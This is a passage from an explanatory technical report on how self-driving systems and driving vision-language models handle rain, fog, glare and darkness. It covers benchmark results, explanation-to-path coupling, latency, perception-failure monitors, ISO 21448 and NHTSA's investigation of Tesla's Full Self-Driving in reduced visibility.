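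The images were degraded in 15 ways, including simulated rain, fog, darkness and water splashed on the lens. GPT-4o's average score on such questions barely changed, from 35.4 to 35.3, while people's fell from 47.7 to 38.3. The scoring also rewards good explanations, and people's scores are lower because they gave none, but the drop shows that the images had lost useful information. A model whose answers stay just as good may have been ignoring that information from the start.

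The models could detect a poor image when the question drew attention to it. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 6 points when the question mentioned rain and by 13 when it mentioned darkness. Some models then replied that the image did not show enough to answer. That would be the safer response in a car, but they rarely gave it unless the question mentioned the problem.

All of these models are now old, and current ones are probably much better at using images. Models in DriveBench also answer in words, so the results don't show whether a model would steer badly. The benchmark's comparison with a black image is still a useful check, because a newer model could also score well by guessing.

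### Whether the explanation guides the path

A driving model could write a sensible explanation and then produce a path unrelated to it. *VLADriveBench* (2026) examines whether the reasoning informs a model's actions or "merely decorate[s] them". *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes two ways to test this. Researchers can edit only the explanation, or remove the object it mentions from the image, and then check whether the path changes.

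Seo and Joa cite earlier work showing that editing the explanation changes the path, and a study in which fewer than half of one driving model's explanations matched the scene. Together, these findings suggest that wrong explanations can lead to wrong paths. In one of Seo and Joa's own examples, Alpamayo 1.5's explanation called for a lane change that the road did not allow, and the path included that lane change.

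They tested how strongly the explanation should count. In each round of refining the path, their software calculates the suggested change with and without the explanation, then combines the two:

Change used = change without + w × (change with − change without)

Setting *w* to 0 removes the explanation's influence, and setting it to 1 gives the original model. The team tried this in 300 simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. A run passed if the car stayed on the road and caused no collision.

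| Weight given to the explanation | Scenes passed | Collisions caused |
|---|---|---|
| None (w = 0) | 243 | 21 |
| Half (w = 0.5) | 254 | 10 |
| Full (w = 1) | 252 | 13 |
| Chosen separately in each round | 262 | 7 |

The explanation seems to help, but following it fully every time is not the best policy. The evidence is modest because each setting had only one run per scene, so a difference of nine scenes could be partly luck. In a separate test that only compared planned paths with recorded ones, removing the explanation improved the paths by 3.3%.

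Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who both work at NVIDIA, found that explanations made the original Alpamayo model's paths more accurate on 1,996 real driving sequences. Suppressing the explanation raised the average path error across clean and degraded images from 2.06 to 2.33 metres. The explanation helped most with lane changes and least with simple lane-keeping.

The same researchers added artificial fog, darkness, brightness and sensor noise to the images. Dense fog raised the average error only from 2.00 to 2.09 metres, but it changed 34% of the explanations. In a typical failure under heavy noise, the explanation changed from keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead to continuing because nothing needed attention. The new explanations were worded just as confidently as the old ones.

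When the explanation changed, the path shifted by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. These figures combine the shifts at all 64 waypoints, by adding up their squares and taking the square root. Dividing by 8, the square root of 64, gives a typical shift per waypoint of about 2.7 metres when the explanation changed and 0.5 metres when it didn't. A sideways shift of 2.7 metres would still put a car partly in the next lane. The experiment did not include rain, drops on the lens or reflections from a wet road.

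### Failing to see and failing to infer

Losing track of the vehicle ahead is a perception error. Continuing would be the right decision if the lane were empty, so better reasoning could fix the mistake only if it made the model re-examine the image. The model would be making an inference error if it correctly detected a mattress tied loosely to a roof but did not predict that the mattress could fall off.

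General-purpose models fail more often at seeing than at reasoning, at least on simple questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with vision than with text and symbols.

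The 73% depends partly on how many of the questions involve pictures, and Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the figure does not estimate how often a driving model would fail to see something. The consistency results may matter more for driving, because a car constantly encounters close variants of a scene as its view shifts slightly from one frame to the next. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to answer correctly every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

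*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) separates the two kinds of failure more directly. It sorts 8,573 wrong first answers from 24 models, on tasks that call for an intuitive reading of a picture:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Misjudging something visible, such as size, shape or direction | 53% |
| Misjudging something the picture implies but does not show | 41% |
| Drawing a wrong conclusion from correct facts | 5% |

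Formal logic is evidently a small part of the problem. But the second group is nearly as large as the first, and it includes much of what a driver infers about debris, such as whether a box has something in it. On questions about what someone can do with an object, 62% of failures came from misjudging size and fit, and a car makes a similar judgement when it decides whether it can clear a ramp. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same reason, so using a second model as a check might catch fewer errors than hoped.

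Models built for driving have trouble with inference too. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested ten of them, along with three general models of similar size, on questions about causes in road scenes. Two language models graded the written reasoning from 0 to 2. One driving model, UniDrive-VLA, averaged 1.21 for linking its answer to the right parts of the scene and 1.24 for identifying how the cause worked, but only 0.74 for recognising the conditions the outcome depended on. A car needs to recognise such conditions to work out that a flooded dip is passable when the water is 10 cm deep but dangerous at 40 cm.

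Language models are therefore likely to help with some failures on real roads more than others. General knowledge about floods could have helped the Waymo in San Antonio, which detected the water but did not stop. Such general knowledge would have been little help to the Tesla that kept approaching a fallen tree at night, if the software never detected the tree. On a wet road at dusk, a model might use the kerb and parked cars to infer where the lane runs, but it first has to tell the paint from the reflections.

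### Current models and the delay they add

Waymo's published research model of this kind is EMMA, which uses Google's Gemini model to plan, detect objects in 3D and understand the road layout. The baseline in Waymo's benchmark is a much simpler version that combines all eight camera views into one 768-by-768-pixel image, uses no earlier frames and writes no reasoning. Its low score is therefore a poor guide to what EMMA can do. Xu and colleagues do not say whether EMMA drives any of Waymo's robotaxis.

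NVIDIA has extended Alpamayo several times in 2026. Version 1.5 added reinforcement learning to make the model's explanations match its paths more closely, though Seo and Joa still found errors in the explanations. The next version, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 32 billion parameters and covers 360° around the car, according to Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*.

Models of this size are slow. Jeon and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1 took about 4 seconds to produce one path on a compact NVIDIA computer built for AI work. The model generated about ten tokens of explanation a second, so a typical explanation took one to two seconds. Most of the remaining time went to processing the images and refining the path. Priyadershi and Frtunikj report 8 to 15 seconds per scene on a data-centre processor.

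At 75 mph, a car travels about 134 metres in 4 seconds. At 40 mph on a wet road, reacting after four seconds instead of one would double the stopping distance, from about 51 metres to about 105.

Some of the delay is avoidable. When Alpamayo proposes several paths at once, it normally writes a separate explanation for each, and six paths took 13.3 seconds. Jeon and colleagues cut this to 4.1 seconds by having all six paths share one explanation and removing some unnecessary copying in memory. The error of the best path rose slightly, from 0.725 to 0.743 metres. Sharing an explanation saves no time when the car needs only one path, and 4.1 seconds is still far too slow for an emergency.

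Developers can also keep the large model out of the car and use it to train a smaller, faster model that reproduces its outputs, an approach known as distillation. IT-Online reports that NVIDIA intended the first Alpamayo models for this purpose, and Verdict describes the same plan for Alpamayo 2 Super. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents Alpamayo 2 Edge, a version for the car's own computer. However, a smaller model may lose some of the large one's general knowledge, and knowledge of rare objects is the easiest to lose because those objects seldom appear in training.

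The other option is to run both kinds of model in the car. Jeon and colleagues note that developers often do this, with the fast model driving while a slow reasoning model checks for hazards. How much this helps depends on the warning time. A car approaching a flooded street at 30 mph, with the water visible from 200 metres away, has about 15 seconds, which is enough for the slow model if it takes four seconds to respond. If a car travelling at 75 mph can first detect a ramp from 100 metres away, it has three seconds, so the fast model has to deal with the ramp alone.

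## How a car can tell that it no longer sees well enough

Degradation detection is software that judges whether a car's sensors still show enough of the road for it to drive safely. If they don't, the car can slow down, hand control to a person or stop. On the wet road at dusk, the car would ideally react before it drifted out of its lane. But the problem can be hard to detect, because when a perception system misses something, its output is often the same as it would be on an empty road.

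### Why a missed object leaves no trace

A false alarm leaves a box with a confidence value, which other software can examine. Suppose three boxes have confidence values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the values are accurate. The expected number of false alarms among them is:

(1 − 0.9) + (1 − 0.8) + (1 − 0.6) = 0.7

A missed object has no box and no confidence value. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) write in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* that "a miss leaves no trace at run time". The car can therefore estimate its precision from its own output, but not its recall.

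Misses can also far outnumber false alarms when conditions differ from those in training. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Oksuz et al., who trained a detector on one collection of driving images and tested it on another. The detector missed 58.1% of the objects, while only 13.2% of its reports were false alarms.

A missed detection is easier to catch when the software was already tracking the object. If a car ahead vanishes between two frames without leaving the view or passing behind anything, the software can treat that as a warning. This check can't catch an object that the software never detected, because there is no track to interrupt.

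### Checking the lens and the air

The simplest checks look for damage to the image itself. While a car is moving, nearly everything in the picture should change, so a patch that stays the same for several seconds is probably dirt on the lens. This works less well for rain, because drops run down the glass and the wiper keeps moving them.

A blur detector measures how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. Along one row of the image, it can calculate for each pixel:

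Sharpness = left neighbour + right neighbour − 2 × pixel

Software can look for blur by adding the brightness of each pixel's two neighbors and subtracting twice the pixel's own. At a sharp edge between asphalt with a brightness of 10 and paint at 30, this gives 20 on one side and −20 on the other. If a raindrop spreads the same edge over four equal steps, the values shrink to 5 and −5, with zeros between them. The sum of the squares falls from 800 to 50, so a low total over a patch suggests blur. But plain asphalt also gives a low total, and a headlight smeared by the wiper can add sharp edges that raise it. The software therefore has to compare the patch with earlier frames or with another camera's view.

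Fog degrades the view even through clean glass. In a standard model of fog, named after Koschmieder, the difference in brightness between two neighbouring surfaces shrinks with distance *d*:

Remaining difference = original difference × exp(−βd)

Suppose lane paint is 20 units brighter than the road at 20 metres and 10 units brighter at 60 metres. The difference has halved over 40 metres, so β is 0.017 per metre. By convention, visibility is the distance at which 5% of the difference remains, which here is about 173 metres.

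That is much further than the car can safely rely on. If its detector needs 30% of the original difference, it can detect things only up to about 70 metres away. With a one-second reaction time and a friction coefficient of 0.5, the car can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at 48 mph or less. The software can therefore use a visibility estimate to set a speed limit without detecting any particular hazard.

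The model assumes uniform fog in daylight. It doesn't account for drops on the windscreen or a lamp reflected in the road, and worn paint in the distance would make the air seem foggier than it is.

### Calibrating confidence

Confidence values are useful for monitoring only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the boxes rated at 0.8 contain real objects. Neural networks are often overconfident. A common correction divides the raw scores by a number *T* before applying softmax:

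p₁ = exp(z₁/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + exp(z₃/T))

Developers choose *T* using images with known answers. With *T* = 2, the raw scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 used earlier for the ramp give 50% car instead of 66%. The more extreme scores of 9.0, 1.0 and 0.1 still give 97%, so a badly wrong answer can still have very high confidence.

Calibration also doesn't restore what the weather has hidden. In work by Kuzucu et al., which Taylor and colleagues summarise, recalibration reduced a measure of confidence error in artificial fog from 18.5 to 10.0, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

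Taylor and colleagues instead adjust the threshold at which the detector reports an object. For each kind of weather, they take *n* labelled images and choose the highest threshold that satisfies:

(n × average share missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ permitted share missed

With 99 labelled images and a permitted miss rate of 20%, the detector may miss at most 19.2% of the objects in those images. The small margin allows for the limited sample. The method then guarantees an average miss rate of at most 20% on new images, provided those images resemble the labelled ones.

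The team tested this with YOLOv8x, a widely used camera detector, on two collections of road images. DAWN contains images of fog, rain, snow and sand, and BDD100K includes images of driving at night.

| Images | How the team set the threshold | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | Once for all weather | 25.1% | – |
| DAWN, each kind of weather | Separately | 18.8% to 19.4% | 1.6 to 6.2 |
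| BDD100K, night | On clear days | 28% to 36% | – |
| BDD100K, night | Separately | Within the 20% limit | 43 to 117 |

A threshold that works on a clear day evidently can't be trusted at night. A car could not brake for 43 false alarms in every image, let alone 117, and even with that many false alarms it would miss up to a fifth of the objects. No threshold can recover an object for which the detector never proposes a box.

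The method also requires the car to identify the weather, and the team's camera-based weather estimators could not reliably distinguish fog from other conditions. Taylor and colleagues therefore propose setting the trade-off between false alarms and misses directly. If a developer would accept λ false alarms to avoid one miss, the software keeps every box whose calibrated probability is at least 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 20, that is 4.8%, the same as the threshold for braking when an impact is 20 times as bad as a needless stop. They plan to add a guaranteed limit on misses to this version.

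### Disagreement between sensors and models

A second sensor gives the car some evidence of what the first one missed. If the errors of the camera and the radar are unrelated, the camera's recall is roughly:

Camera recall = vehicles that both report / vehicles that the radar reports

Suppose the radar tracks 50 vehicles over a few minutes and the camera also detects 48 of them, a recall of 96%. The car then turns towards a low sun, and the camera detects only 20 of the next 50. The camera's estimated recall has dropped to 40%, which is a strong reason for the car to slow down even if the lane ahead looks empty.

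The estimate is too high if the two sensors tend to miss the same objects, because the calculation leaves those objects out. Yatbaz and colleagues raise a related objection in their earlier review, that comparing outputs works only if enough of them are correct. A car that has only cameras can still compare overlapping views, but a low sun may blind several cameras at once.

Developers can also run several models on the same image and check whether they disagree. In the simulated stop-sign tests, Vassilev and colleagues found that the results of their five detectors varied most in dense fog with a low sun. But all five missed the sign when the parked ambulance partly hid it, so a monitor that looked only for disagreement would not have detected the problem.

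### Monitors trained to predict misses

A monitor can also learn which patterns in the detector's internal activity accompany a missed object. Training requires recordings in which people have marked every object, so that the software can label each frame by whether the detector missed something. On the road, the monitor relies only on the detector's internal activity.

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) describe a monitor they built for a lidar detector called CenterPoint. The monitor reduces each of 640 internal channels to five statistics, such as the average and the maximum, and tracks how these 3,200 numbers change over four frames, or 1.5 seconds. A frame counts as an error if the detector misses any road user up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. By this definition, 15% of the 6,019 test frames were errors.

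The researchers measured the chance that a monitor gives a higher alarm score to a random error frame than to a random good one. Guessing would score 0.5. TRIM scored 0.704, and a version that used only one frame scored 0.686. Using the detector's own confidence as the warning scored 0.436, worse than guessing, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects and so are more likely to include one that the detector identifies with high confidence.

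An alarm from TRIM is still weak evidence of a miss. The last column below applies the published rates to the test frames:

| Error frames caught | Good frames wrongly flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% |

At the strictest setting, an alarm raises the probability that the detector has missed something only from 15% to 18%, and it doesn't show where the missed object is. A planner could respond by leaving a longer gap, but the alarm is hardly a reason to stop. Yatbaz and colleagues likewise describe TRIM as a lightweight supervisory signal that can't serve as a safety mechanism on its own.

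The monitor predicted errors 1.5 seconds ahead nearly as well, with a score of 0.687 for a version that used one more set of internal features. This may be partly because some of the errors had already begun and continued.

Such monitors rely on the detector's internal activity, which may look normal even when the detector is missing someone. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) adds a large, general-purpose image model as an outside reference. It trains the monitor specifically on missed people and uses mismatches between the two models as a sign that the detector's output is unreliable.

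### What ISO 21448 asks

Ordinary checks for faulty parts don't cover a working sensor that can't see through glare. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers this kind of hazard, termed a lack of "safety of the intended functionality". It applies to both driver assistance and automated driving systems. Under the standard, a triggering condition is a circumstance, such as a low sun over wet asphalt, that leads a system working as designed to behave dangerously.

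The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers should test the system in each known hazardous scenario and reduce the risk to a level they have justified in advance. They can improve the sensors or software, narrow the operational design domain or hand control to the driver. They must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road while using driver assistance.

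Nobody can write a test for a triggering condition that nobody has thought of. For these, the standard calls for a search, through long road trials, randomised simulation and reports from cars in service, and for an argument that the remaining risk is acceptably small. If a failure has never occurred in *N* miles, a common rule gives the highest rate still consistent with that record, at 95% confidence:

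Highest plausible rate = 3 / N

A kind of failure that never occurred in Waymo's 220 million driverless miles could still happen as often as once every 73 million miles. If only 5% of those miles were in rain, a failure specific to rain could happen as often as once every 3.7 million rainy miles. Both estimates assume that the software stayed the same throughout, but it changed. ISO 21448 leaves developers to propose how much risk is acceptable, so following the standard doesn't by itself establish that a car is safe in rain.

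### The Tesla visibility investigation

The best-documented test on real roads of whether a car can detect its own degraded vision is a US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which began after a death on Interstate 17 in Arizona. KQED dates the crash to just after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023, though NHTSA gives 28 November. Johna Story, 71, had got out of her vehicle to help direct traffic around cars that had crashed in blinding sun glare. A Tesla Model Y with Full Self-Driving engaged then hit her at high speed, according to TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*.

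NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes, including Story's, in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. By March 2026, the count had reached nine, with one death and one other injury. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not recognise that common conditions had impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver, until just before impact.

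NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed this first stage, describes further crashes in Tesla's records. In each, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and warned the driver too late or not at all. There may be more such crashes, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying them consistently.

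None of this is direct evidence about rain. In its July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions the car cannot clear, and notes that wipers may clear "general rain". But AAA's windscreen-spray test suggests wipers are not always enough. The investigation has not tested glare off a wet road either.

Tesla introduced degradation detection around mid-2021, when it began removing radar. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it.

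On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also claimed a more basic solution, a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" that it said eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. This presumably means giving the network the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture. Raw readings could preserve contrast that the processing discards, but they can't restore detail where the sensor has saturated, and they can't remove veiling glare, fog or dust. When NHTSA closed the first stage, it did not know which cars had the updated degradation detection. In July, it asked Tesla for the photon-counting test results and a list of the cars and software versions that use it.

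On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. NHTSA's opening notice (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, adds six more recent incidents, and raises concerns about the updated detection software as well as the original. An upgrade means the agency has found enough to suggest that the problem may be real and significant, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. It could eventually be the basis for a recall, according to TTNews' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026).

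Several of NHTSA's 24 requests concern the balance between misses and false alarms. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and the agency wants to know why and to see any evidence of how this affected drivers. It also asks whether changes meant to reduce false alarms and needless braking in poor visibility made the software miss more. Another request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

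Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on false alarms, photon counting and the radar document. The public may not learn much from the replies. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents then in the public file were redacted or were requests for redaction.

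Tesla has since settled the lawsuit brought by Story's daughter on undisclosed terms. It has also told investors that it changed the cameras on older vehicles to address the visibility problems. Digital Trends described the investigation as still active in October, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall or closed the case by early December 2026.

### Handing over to a driver

With driver assistance, the car warns a person who should already be watching the road. Suppose a distracted driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the scene and act. At 75 mph, the car covers 168 metres in that time. If fog limits detection to 70 metres, the car detects a stopped vehicle about two seconds before impact. A warning triggered then would come too late, so the software has to warn about the fog itself at least 100 metres earlier, plus braking distance.

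Having the driver take over also helps only if the driver can see better than the cameras. Other cars had already crashed before Story's death, which suggests that people were struggling with the glare too. In such conditions, slowing the car immediately is probably safer than sounding an alert and holding the same speed.

Tesla's public messages may also make drivers less ready to take over. NHTSA's letter quotes a post in which Elon Musk wrote that the system "can operate in all conditions", in reply to someone who said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Version 15 of the software, which Tesla began releasing in November 2026, adjusts its speed better in bad weather, according to Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*. But UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15* reports that it also monitors driver attention less strictly in the faster driving profiles, where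 the car travels farthest during any delay in the driver's response.

### Measuring the weather and limiting service

A driverless car has nobody to take over, so its operator has to keep it out of bad conditions or have it respond to them by itself. Waymo's *What's in the forecast* (2022) describes how the company's cars measure weather as they drive. Software classifies the conditions and estimates their intensity from raindrops on the sensor windows and other sensor data. Waymo combined this data with readings from dedicated visibility instruments to produce a numerical estimate of visibility.

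Waymo combines the estimates from many cars into a local weather map. Official weather stations are typically at airports, and conditions at San Francisco's airport can differ greatly from those in the city's Sunset district. Waymo says its cars also detect drizzle that wets the road but does not show up on weather radar. It uses the map to decide where and when to operate, and to define the operational design domain. In this account, Waymo gives no error rates and no visibility limit at which a car must stop. The floods of 2026 showed that weather restrictions can fail when conditions change within minutes.

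NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September with a small number of driverless Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. A passenger can't respond to an alert by taking over, so the car has to slow or stop on its own when it detects that it no longer sees well enough.

Stopping can also be dangerous. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes a Model 3 that stopped in the centre lane of a Florida motorway at night in October 2025, with driver assistance engaged. A lorry knocked it into a second lorry and the driver died, 25 days before the similar death in Mesa, Arizona. Tesla redacted its account of both crashes, so nothing links them to poor visibility, but they show why a car with impaired sensors should try to leave the traffic lanes before stopping.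 It must still be able to see the hard shoulder and any vehicle already on it to do this, so it has more options if it acts while its view is only partly degraded.

Acting early means more false alarms. Suppose the view is too poor in 1% of a fleet's driving minutes, and a detector flags 95% of those minutes and 2% of the others. In 10,000 minutes, it raises 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so if the cars stopped at every alarm, about two-thirds of the stops would be needless. If each car waited for a second alarm a minute later, and the detector's errors were unrelated, there would be about four needless stops and 90 correct ones. But at 30 mph a car would travel half a mile while it waited, and a detector that mistakes a smooth stretch of road for a poor view may do so again a minute later. Slowing at the first alarm and pulling over at the second would avoid most of the needless stops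 without keeping the car at full speed while it waits.

Suspending a whole fleet carries a less visible risk, because some of its passengers will drive themselves through the same storm. Suppose robotaxis normally crash at a fifth of the human rate, and rain multiplies the human rate by 1.57, as in the earlier example. The robotaxis would remain safer than human drivers until rain multiplied their crash rate by almost eight. If half the passengers stayed home instead of driving, suspending service would reduce crashes once rain multiplied the robotaxis' rate by about four.
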